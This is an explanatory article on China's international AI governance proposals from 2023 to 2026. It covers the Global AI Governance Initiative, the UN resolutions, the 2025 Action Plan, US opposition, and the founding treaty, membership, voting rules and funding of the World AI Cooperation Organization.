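# China's proposals for global AI governance and the World AI Cooperation Organization

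## 2023 and 2024: the Global AI Governance Initiative and the turn to the United Nations

Since October 2023 China has promoted its own programme for governing artificial intelligence (AI) internationally. Under the programme, the United Nations has the central role, each state keeps control over AI on its own territory, and developing countries get better access to the technology. The programme led to a treaty, signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body outside the UN system.

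AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. By 2023, most international agreements on it came from groups led by rich countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, adopted AI principles in 2019. Ministers from the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large industrial democracies, issued a statement on AI in 2023. The UN report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), written by an expert panel that the Secretary-General had set up, examined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. It found that 118 countries took part in none of them and only seven countries, all developed, took part in all of them.

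Those seven are the members of the G7, and no other country could have scored seven out of seven because the sample included a G7 statement. The figure of 118 is more informative, since it includes 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. Two of the seven texts appeared after China published its proposals in October 2023, so at least 118 countries were outside the other five at that time. China is not among the 118 because it belongs to the Group of 20, whose AI principles were in the sample. Its complaints about exclusion from these agreements are therefore mostly on behalf of other countries.

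### What China proposed in October 2023

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) tied it to three of Xi's broader initiatives, on development, security and civilization. Five days after the announcement, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative as a document of the General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN member states (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

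The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is a non-binding, two-page text with three opening paragraphs and eleven paragraphs of proposals. Much of it, including the passages on privacy, fairness and ethical review, could appear in an OECD document. Its claims about sovereignty, inclusion and "exclusive groups" set it apart.

China wants suppliers of AI products and services to respect the sovereignty of the countries they supply and strictly obey their laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order. An American company that offered a chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese content rules, and a Chinese company selling to Brazil would have to follow Brazilian law, which is what most governments already expect of foreign firms.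 The principle against interference is less clear, because China does not define interference or propose who would judge when it has happened. Critics argue that governments can use the principle to shield their control of information.

In the Initiative, China says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of "social system" matters to China because it rules out treating a country differently for being governed by one party, while the references to size and strength matter to small and poor states. China also calls for sharing AI knowledge, releasing AI to the public on open-source terms, and giving developing countries a larger voice and practical help. These measures are meant to close what diplomats call the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot. The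 Initiative does not specify an amount of money, offer computing power or set a date.

In the Initiative, China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a diplomatic term for sanctions that a state imposes without UN authority. China does not name any country there, but three months earlier, at the Security Council, Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and technological barriers to hold others back.

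That country is the United States, and the barriers are mainly its export controls on chips. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful of these chips and of the machines for making them. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's announcement. The timing probably explains little about the wording, because Zhang had made the same complaint in July and the original controls were a year old. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson had also criticised the new rules on 13 October, before they were issued, based on press reports, according to Global Times' *China opposes US politicizing, instrumentalizing trade measures* (2023), a report in Chinese state media.

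Nvidia had designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that stayed just under the 2022 US limit on how fast chips can exchange data but could still run advanced AI workloads. In 2023, the US Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping that limit and adding one on performance density, roughly the computing power of a chip relative to its size. It also began to require a licence for sales of controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the rules covered even Nvidia's best consumer gaming card and restricted sales to more than 40 countries besides China and Macau, partly because chips sold there might end up in China.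 This presumably gave some governments their own reason to listen to Chinese complaints about supply chains.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, arguing that advanced chips can speed up military planning and signals intelligence and support facial recognition systems used to violate human rights. China treats them as an attempt to preserve technological dominance. The two sides disagree about whether security can justify denying a country the means to build AI. The Initiative does not resolve this, because it has no security exception and no test for telling a legitimate control from an obstructive one. China's objection is also in some tension with its own first principle, because a state that decides what its companies may export is exercising sovereignty too.

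Chinese officials soon explicitly linked access to AI technology with rules for governing it. In a transcript in Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, attacks a "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain and asks how countries can govern AI together if they cannot develop it together. Taken at face value, this makes access to technology a condition of cooperation on rules, which is a bargaining position as well as a principle.

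### Safety and a UN institution

In the short part of the Initiative on safety, China proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with different treatment for different tiers and categories. It calls on developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable, ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. It also urges all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI. China does not specify who would run the tests, how the tiers would be divided, or what would happen to a system that failed. Ambassador Zhang had used stronger language at the Security Council in July, calling for humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", but the Initiative does not include that proposal.

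The last paragraph of the text proved the most important for what followed. In it, China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". China committed only to supporting discussions and did not describe the institution's members, powers, budget or relation to existing UN agencies. The organization that China eventually founded is not part of the UN.

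### The older argument over the internet

Much of the 2023 programme, including the claim to sovereignty and the wish for a UN body, comes from China's earlier position on the internet. In its 2010 white paper *The Internet in China*, China's State Council Information Office declared that the internet within Chinese territory falls under Chinese sovereignty, and that others should respect this. It also supported an "authoritative and just" organization under the UN to administer the internet worldwide.

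The principle that each state decides how to govern digital technology and information on its territory later became known as cyber sovereignty. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015), Xi derived it from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. He concluded that each country may choose its own path of development, model of regulation and public policies for the internet, and that no country should interfere in another's affairs or pursue "cyber hegemony". According to China Media Project's *Internet Sovereignty* (2015), China in practice reserves the right to control the flow of information within and across its borders.

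Few governments would reject the bare principle, as the Internet Governance Project's *Reading Tea Leaves* (2010), a comment by specialists in internet policy, pointed out when the white paper appeared. It also noted that the internet's core infrastructure works across borders. The dispute was over who writes the common rules. Under multilateral governance, only states make them, usually in a body such as the UN, while under multistakeholder governance companies, technical experts and civil society also take part. Much of the internet runs on the multistakeholder model. ICANN, a non-profit corporation, coordinates domain names, and engineers agree on technical standards in the Internet Engineering Task Force. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) recounts how American diplomats defended this arrangement, which China had to accept but remained wary of.

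China's own statements have always been less stark than the contrast between multilateral and multistakeholder governance suggests. In 2015 Xi called for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", with roles for internet companies, technical communities and individual citizens. The Initiative similarly welcomes companies, research institutes and civil organizations, and even uses the phrase "multiple stakeholders", but it also calls for decisions by consensus and full respect for differences between countries' policies. The most natural reading is that governments decide and everyone else may contribute, though the text also supports a reading that gives other participants a larger role.

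By 2023, China's AI programme went further than its internet doctrine in one respect, by also demanding access to a technology whose key components other countries could withhold. The white paper had mainly defended China's authority over a network that had already reached its territory. The demand for access appeals to governments with no particular interest in censorship.

### Bletchley, then New York

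China also took part in processes run by Western governments. Two weeks after Xi's announcement, it attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed the resulting declaration. According to a UK government release (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it, as did the European Union. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories acknowledged that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. This language is blunter than anything in the Initiative. So China was willing to endorse a Western text on severe risk, at least one that imposed no obligations. However, it did not have consistent access to such processes. Later in November, American and British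 agencies published guidelines for secure AI development with 21 agencies from other countries. Every G7 member was represented, but Geopolitechs observed that China was not involved.

The United States moved first at the UN, where China could not be left out. On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (78/265), without a vote. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's resolution, number 78/311, followed on 1 July with more than 140 sponsors and American support. The Assembly also adopted it by consensus, which means that no state insisted on a vote, though some of the 193 members may have disliked parts of the text. Neither resolution is binding.

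The Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), reuses much of the definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the American one, including its reference to human rights. Both resolutions exclude military AI, resolve to bridge the AI divide, and support technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owners of a technology free to refuse.

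The two resolutions differ in what they ask governments to do. The American text, *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), calls for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law and encourages many safeguards, including risk testing before deployment, incident reporting and labels on AI-generated content. The Chinese text is about capacity-building, the training, technology and institutional help that let a country use and regulate AI itself. It encourages richer states to offer training courses, technical assistance, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres, tailored to each recipient's policies and priorities. Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as China's UN ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary and the American one "more general".

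The resolution omits the sharpest claims of the 2023 Initiative. Basu describes the resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty, but it does not contain the word "sovereignty", nor does it mention exclusive groups, supply chains or coercive measures. The Assembly stressed "multi-stakeholder collaboration". Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the relevant operative paragraph gives the UN a central role in "international development cooperation", a much older and less controversial idea. China probably gave up the contested language to get consensus, although the public record of the adoption does not prove it.

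The resolution still touches on the dispute over chips. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and on the day it was adopted, Fu used this phrase to criticize a new US proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The United States had just supported the resolution. The vague wording made agreement possible and left each side free to interpret it to fit its own policy.

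China then organized diplomatic efforts around capacity-building. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, addressed a high-level meeting on the subject at the UN, attended by Serbia's president and ministers from Indonesia and Zambia. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang Yi, 2024), he announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which is separate from the broader action plan of 2025. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the speech, Wang also repeated a demand that the resolution had left out, for an AI governance mechanism within the UN that would be open to every country.

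On 3 December 2024 China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building in New York. In UN practice, a group of friends is an informal group of states that promotes a shared cause but cannot adopt rules. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* reports that representatives from more than 80 countries attended the first meeting, and *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, lists the United States, Britain and France among them. Attendance shows interest in the topic, or at least in China's work on it, but is weak evidence of support for China's wider programme. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) records a later meeting at UN headquarters on 5 May 2026, still chaired by China and Zambia.

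## 2025: the Action Plan and the proposal for a new organization

By early 2025, China's programme still had no institution that could run projects or write rules. Premier Li Qiang, China's head of government, proposed one on 26 July 2025 when he opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly government-sponsored event in Shanghai. More than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organizations attended the opening, according to *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025).

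### Li Qiang's offer

Li warned that AI could become "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", as Sobhan reported in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025). The obstacles he listed included a short supply of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent, according to Cyprus Mail's *China’s Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025). He did not name the United States, but the remark about chips was almost certainly a complaint about American export controls. Li also called AI governance fragmented and wanted a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. A new organization could reduce this fragmentation if most countries joined, but would otherwise add to it.

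Li offered to share China's experience and AI products, especially with the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). He also promised joint research and more sharing of open-source technology, China's state news agency Xinhua reported in *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). This offer was more credible than it would have been in 2023. Sobhan noted that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had introduced a model that matched leading American systems despite using less advanced chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. The London think tank Chatham House argued in *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) that such models attract countries that want more control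 over vital technology than a contract with an American provider would give them. Those countries still need chips, electricity and engineers to run the models.

According to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), China wanted the organization to help countries cooperate on innovation, help the Global South build its own AI capacity, and align countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. China hoped that this alignment would gradually produce a global framework and international standards. It was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu presented the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, according to W.Media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing*.

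China did not announce who could join, how members would vote, whether the organization could make binding rules, or who would pay for it. It also did not settle whether the organization would belong to the UN. Basu calls the proposal "light on logistical and administrative details". China offered to discuss the arrangements with countries willing to join. This gave early members a chance to shape the organization, though China had already set its aims and suggested basing it in a Chinese city.

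### What the Action Plan contains

The conference also released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) on 26 July. The plan's thirteen points cover six subjects.

| Subject | What China calls for | Most specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, data and energy (points 4, 6 and 7) | Faster construction of clean power, networks and data centres; better training data; AI that uses fewer resources | Joint standards for energy and water efficiency; exploring a global platform for sharing data |
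| Innovation and use (points 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9) | Wider use of AI in industry, farming and public services; fewer technology barriers; open-source communities that cross borders | Regular safety assessments of AI systems in public services |
| Standards (point 8) | More dialogue between national standards bodies; faster work on security, industry and ethics standards | Support for three existing international standards organizations |
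| Safety (point 10) | Timely risk assessment; different treatment for different tiers of risk; more research | A system for testing AI; shared information on risks and threats; emergency response |
| Capacity-building (point 12) | Practical help from leading AI countries for developing ones | Joint laboratories, training programmes and datasets; mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| The UN and other participants (points 11 and 13) | The UN as "main channel"; exchanges among companies, researchers and officials | Support for two new UN bodies on AI |

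None of these measures has a budget, a deadline or a named government responsible for it. China addresses the plan to "all parties" and mostly uses phrases such as "we need to", "encourage" and "explore". The plan imposes no binding duties and includes no procedure for checking whether anyone has acted. A document released at a conference could not have bound other states, but China could have attached figures to what it would do itself. Ma gave a figure in September, when he told the UN Security Council that China would provide 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy to developing countries, but he did not give their size or a date.

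China calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The 2023 Initiative had no exception for security, so the word "non-sensitive" is a small concession to governments that restrict exports. China does not define the term, so the United States could reply that the most advanced chips are sensitive.

Under mutual recognition of safety assessments, one country would accept the results of tests done in another. This could help small states that cannot afford to test advanced models themselves. They would also depend on the foreign tester's competence and honesty, and the plan has no common test or minimum standard to reduce this risk.

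The Action Plan's point on standards supports the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and two bodies outside the UN, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. China also wanted its proposed organization to work towards international standards for AI governance. Although China put forward the plan and the organization on the same day, the plan does not mention the organization or explain how the work would be divided between it and the three existing bodies.

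### Changes since 2023

The Action Plan focuses more on building and using AI than the Initiative did. China added points on infrastructure, energy, data and public services, while one of the plan's thirteen points covers safety. The main addition on safety is a call for countries to share information about risks and threats.

China also tied its programme more closely to the UN. It now wanted countries to treat the UN as "the main channel" and to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The phrase "main channel" appears in a passage about closing the digital divide and building a "multilateral global digital governance system", so it covers more than development cooperation, where the General Assembly had given the UN a central role in 2024. The wording still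 allows for other channels, including an organization in Shanghai.

The plan's last point is headed "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance". In it, China encourages companies to learn from each other and encourages think tanks to create platforms for exchange, but gives neither a share in decisions. This fits China's older position on internet governance.

The Action Plan omits several of the Initiative's more contentious passages, including those on exclusive groups, coercive measures, interference in other countries' affairs and military AI. It retains respect for national sovereignty but does not mention human rights. Ma still repeated the Initiative's complaints at the Security Council in September, when he criticised countries for cutting supply chains, drawing ideological lines and stretching the concept of national security too far. China seems to have kept its dispute with the United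 States for speeches and written the plan for a wider audience.

### The American plan

Three days before Li's speech, the White House published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One of its three parts is about diplomacy and security. In it, the Trump administration complains that too many international efforts on AI, at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere, have promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The administration tells the Departments of State and Commerce to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence".

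The American plan's diplomacy went well beyond countering China, though Basu describes it as limited to that. The administration also wanted to export complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It planned to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, press allies to adopt the same controls, and use tariffs and other measures against those who undercut them. In *Reading between the lines*, a collection of comments on the two plans, an Atlantic Council expert observed that the American text treats partners largely as potential customers or obstacles.

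Both governments were therefore offering their technology to third countries. The American plan limited its offer to members of an alliance, attached security requirements, and named the departments that would carry it out. China's offer was nominally open to every country but much vaguer, so a government choosing between the two in July 2025 could see roughly what Washington would sell and on what conditions, but would have had to ask Beijing for its terms.

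### Two UN bodies and an American refusal

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments had agreed to establish in the Global Digital Compact. Their mandates, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), exclude military AI.

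The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they write one report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it.

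The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, experts and civil society, lasting up to two days and alternating between Geneva and New York. Its topics include safe AI, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. After the second Dialogue, in 2027, its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which is the closest either body comes to negotiation. Both bodies depend on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and the General Assembly may reconsider their terms when it reviews the Compact in its session beginning in September 2027.

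China had backed both bodies in the Action Plan a month before the Assembly settled their terms. Ma welcomed the bodies at the Security Council on 24 September and said that China supported a central role for the UN in AI governance, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of the meeting. The bodies place few constraints on China, since neither can inspect Chinese companies or issue legally binding criticism of Chinese laws. For the same reason, both fall well short of the "international institution to govern AI" that China had wanted the UN to discuss in 2023. They also cannot run training programmes or set standards, two of the tasks closest to what China had in mind for its own organization.

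Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke immediately after Ma. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he said. Sources differ on how the sentence ended. The United Nations, in *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, quotes him as rejecting centralized control "in global governance of AI", while Axios (2025) has "and global governance of AI". Only the first version would leave room for international rules without a central authority. Kratsios removed most of the doubt in February 2026, when he said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

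He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation, encourages centralization and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". He also called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation. His objection to centralized control applies less to the two new UN bodies, which control nothing, than to what such bodies might become. No country, including the United States, had insisted on a vote when the Assembly created the two bodies.

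Kratsios also appealed to "the independence and sovereignty of nations" and promised to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. The Trump administration saw sovereignty as a reason to keep international bodies away from AI and make deals between states instead. China, too, presents its programme as a defence of sovereignty, but it wanted international bodies in which each state would keep control of its own policy.

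### Xi's endorsement in Gyeongju

The proposal for a new organization had so far come from Li and the Foreign Ministry. On 1 November 2025, Xi presented it at a meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, of leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States. In his speech, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), he called the body the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and said he hoped it would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. He also offered to work with all APEC members on AI literacy and on narrowing the AI divide in the region.

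It was the first time China's top leader had formally put the idea to a multilateral leaders' summit, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi's backing made it harder for China to drop the proposal, but he added no details about membership, powers or funding. TechInformed reported that the APEC leaders endorsed a separate project, the APEC AI Initiative, to support AI capacity in the region from 2026 to 2030.

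## 2026: the founding agreement and how the organization is meant to work

On 17 June 2026, the State Council Information Office presented a white paper on global governance, and Fudan University recorded that China was stepping up preparations for WAICO and welcoming all parties to join. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization ("the Agreement") in Shanghai.

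Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the other signatories included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and a deputy chief of staff to Russia's president. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them represented by their ambassadors in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the number of signatory countries to 37.

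The number of founding members has since risen by one, to 38. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited that figure on 9 November without naming the newest member, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

The 38 "founding members" are signatories, and each becomes a member in the legal sense once it has ratified the Agreement and the Agreement is in force. A government that signs a treaty of this kind accepts the text and signals that it intends to join. It is bound only after it ratifies the treaty, which means formally confirming its consent, often after a vote in parliament. A state that did not sign can join a concluded treaty in a single step, called accession.

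### Who signed

The list of the first 37 countries comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC counts Russia as Asian and Georgia as European. It also describes the eight later countries as having acceded, although they signed.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
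|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

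Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are probably the most valuable countries on the list for China, since all three are large democracies that also work closely with Western governments. The 37 include no member of the G7 or the European Union. India, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also absent, and all of them have money or technical skill that a new AI organization could use. China is the only country on the list whose companies build models close to the best in the world.

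More than 80 countries attended the first meeting of the Group of Friends in 2024, compared with WAICO's first 37 signatories, but attending committed them to nothing. Five foreign governments were named as present when Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu explained the proposal in July 2025. Of these, Russia and South Africa signed a year later, while Qatar, South Korea and Germany did not. Only 13 of the first 37 signatories were African, although most African countries had taken part in none of the initiatives that the UN's expert panel examined.

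SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, and China alone makes up more than two-fifths of that.

### Purposes and functions

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the main articles of the Agreement. Article 2 lists four purposes:

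- to develop and apply AI with a "human-centric approach" so that it is available to all;
- to expand international cooperation and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI;
- to bridge the AI divide by making AI technologies and services more accessible;
- to address the risks and effects of AI together, while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

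The Agreement's wording on a non-discriminatory environment is close to a phrase in China's 2024 General Assembly resolution. China can now use that wording to complain about export controls in an organization the United States has not joined. But the Agreement does not oblige anyone to sell chips, and it could not bind non-members.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and sets out its functions, which include capacity-building, joint scientific work, support for an open-source ecosystem, and a platform to match supply and demand among members. For example, a health ministry that needed software for reading X-rays might use the platform to find a hospital or company in another member country that had some. SESEC lists WAICO's three work priorities as capacity-building, matching supply and demand, and support for the UN.

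WAICO is also supposed to "align and coordinate" members' AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy and promote interoperability. This function goes back to Li Qiang's 2025 proposal and has the most potential to affect countries outside the organization. If several dozen governments wrote the same technical requirements into their procurement rules, any company that wanted to sell to them would have to comply. The members would first have to agree on the requirements and then adopt them at home.

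The civilian limit matches the mandates of the two UN bodies created in 2025. It presumably made the Agreement easier to sign, because Russia, China and Brazil would have had trouble agreeing on military AI. The limit is harder to apply to the technology, because the same model can analyse satellite images of both crops and troops.

### No inspectors and no penalties

None of the articles that Magliveras sets out allows WAICO to inspect a member's AI systems or penalize a member for what it builds or how it regulates. Article 5 provides for only two organs, a Council of the member states and a Secretariat, with no inspectorate or tribunal. The Council may create subsidiary bodies, but they would have no right to enter a laboratory in a member country without that country's consent.

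It is a little less clear whether WAICO can bind its members. Some of the Council's decisions will create obligations, above all the annual contributions that members must pay. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could also produce "hard law" on AI, in the form of binding principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. But an international organization can generally bind its members only as far as its founding treaty allows, and none of the functions in Article 3 is a power to legislate. They include aligning rules and building consensus, which governments do voluntarily. Unless the members later give the Council more authority, WAICO will most likely produce recommendations and shared standards that each government can adopt or ignore.

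This suits China's long-held position on sovereignty. SESEC notes that the organization is to respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and a strong inspectorate would fit poorly with both. This arrangement also means that the fourth purpose in Article 2, addressing the risks of AI, depends on what each member chooses to do. A government that found a dangerous flaw in one of its own models could share the information through WAICO, but nothing in those articles would require it to.

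### How the Council decides

Article 6 makes the Council the decision-making body. It meets in plenary session every year and elects a Chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Agreement does not describe the Chairperson's powers, and Magliveras presumes that later rules of procedure will define them. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

According to SESEC, the Council can grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations. SESEC does not mention companies or civil society groups as possible observers, and neither has a seat on the Council. In the terms of the earlier debate over internet governance, WAICO is a multilateral body.

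Under Article 7, a session needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members, and the Council normally decides by consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Assuming each member has one vote and everyone present casts it, the numbers are as follows.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
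|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three, apparently from rounding fractions down. Thirteen votes out of 20 is 65%, short of two-thirds, so 14 are needed. When two members vote, one vote is half, so both must agree.

Abstentions can reduce the number of votes needed to pass a decision. The UN General Assembly does not count members who abstain as voting, and if WAICO adopts the same practice, the two-thirds requirement will apply only to votes for and against. If 26 of 38 members attended and eight abstained, 12 of the remaining 18 votes would be enough. With three members, two of them present, one vote would carry a decision if the other member present abstained. The outcome that worries Magliveras is therefore possible, but that other member could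 prevent it by voting against the decision.

China has no veto under this rule. With all 38 members present, any 13 could block a proposal, including one from China. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the organization, supplying much of the technology and perhaps paying a large share of the costs. The Council will also seek consensus before voting, and small states that hope for Chinese training or investment may be reluctant to object.

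### Money

Article 9 gives WAICO several sources of income, including annual contributions from members. The Council sets the scale for these contributions based on members' contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Each class is assigned a number of units, and a country in a ten-unit class pays ten times as much as a country in a one-unit class. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay.

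Magliveras finds the choice of the UPU scale puzzling. One practical advantage is that almost every country already has a UPU class, so the founders did not have to negotiate a new ranking of rich and poor members. But the scale only determines each member's share of the budget, and the Council has not yet set the total.

WAICO can also accept contributions from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves them and they do not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" the organization's purposes or functions. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund WAICO while the Council was discussing standards for that company's products. The safeguard depends on the Council recognizing when a gift would distort WAICO's work, even though the Council also wants the money. The Council still has to adopt financial regulations, which could address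 this by, for example, requiring WAICO to publish every donation.

The last source of funding is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that WAICO may sell services to members, non-members or other organizations. Together with the matching platform, this provision might give the Secretariat a financial interest in the deals it arranges. The revenue could make WAICO less dependent on its largest contributors, but it would also give the Secretariat a reason to favour projects that generate revenue.

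### Joining, starting and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states, whatever their political system, laws or AI industry. A state that did not sign the agreement can accede, but only if the Council approves its application. If the members cannot agree on an applicant, the voting rule in Article 7 would presumably apply, and admission would require the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

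Under Article 15, the Agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also initiated, needed ten, from countries that together held at least half of its initial capital. The low threshold lets WAICO start work before slower parliaments have voted, but it could begin with only three of its signatories as members. Magliveras warns that WAICO's future would be uncertain if the number then failed to grow.

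The greater problem may be that a small Council could set the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions, which are among its first tasks. With three members, any two could form a quorum and adopt all of these. Later members could change them, but only by consensus or a two-thirds vote. Brazil or Indonesia might therefore have more influence by ratifying early than by waiting to see how the organization develops.

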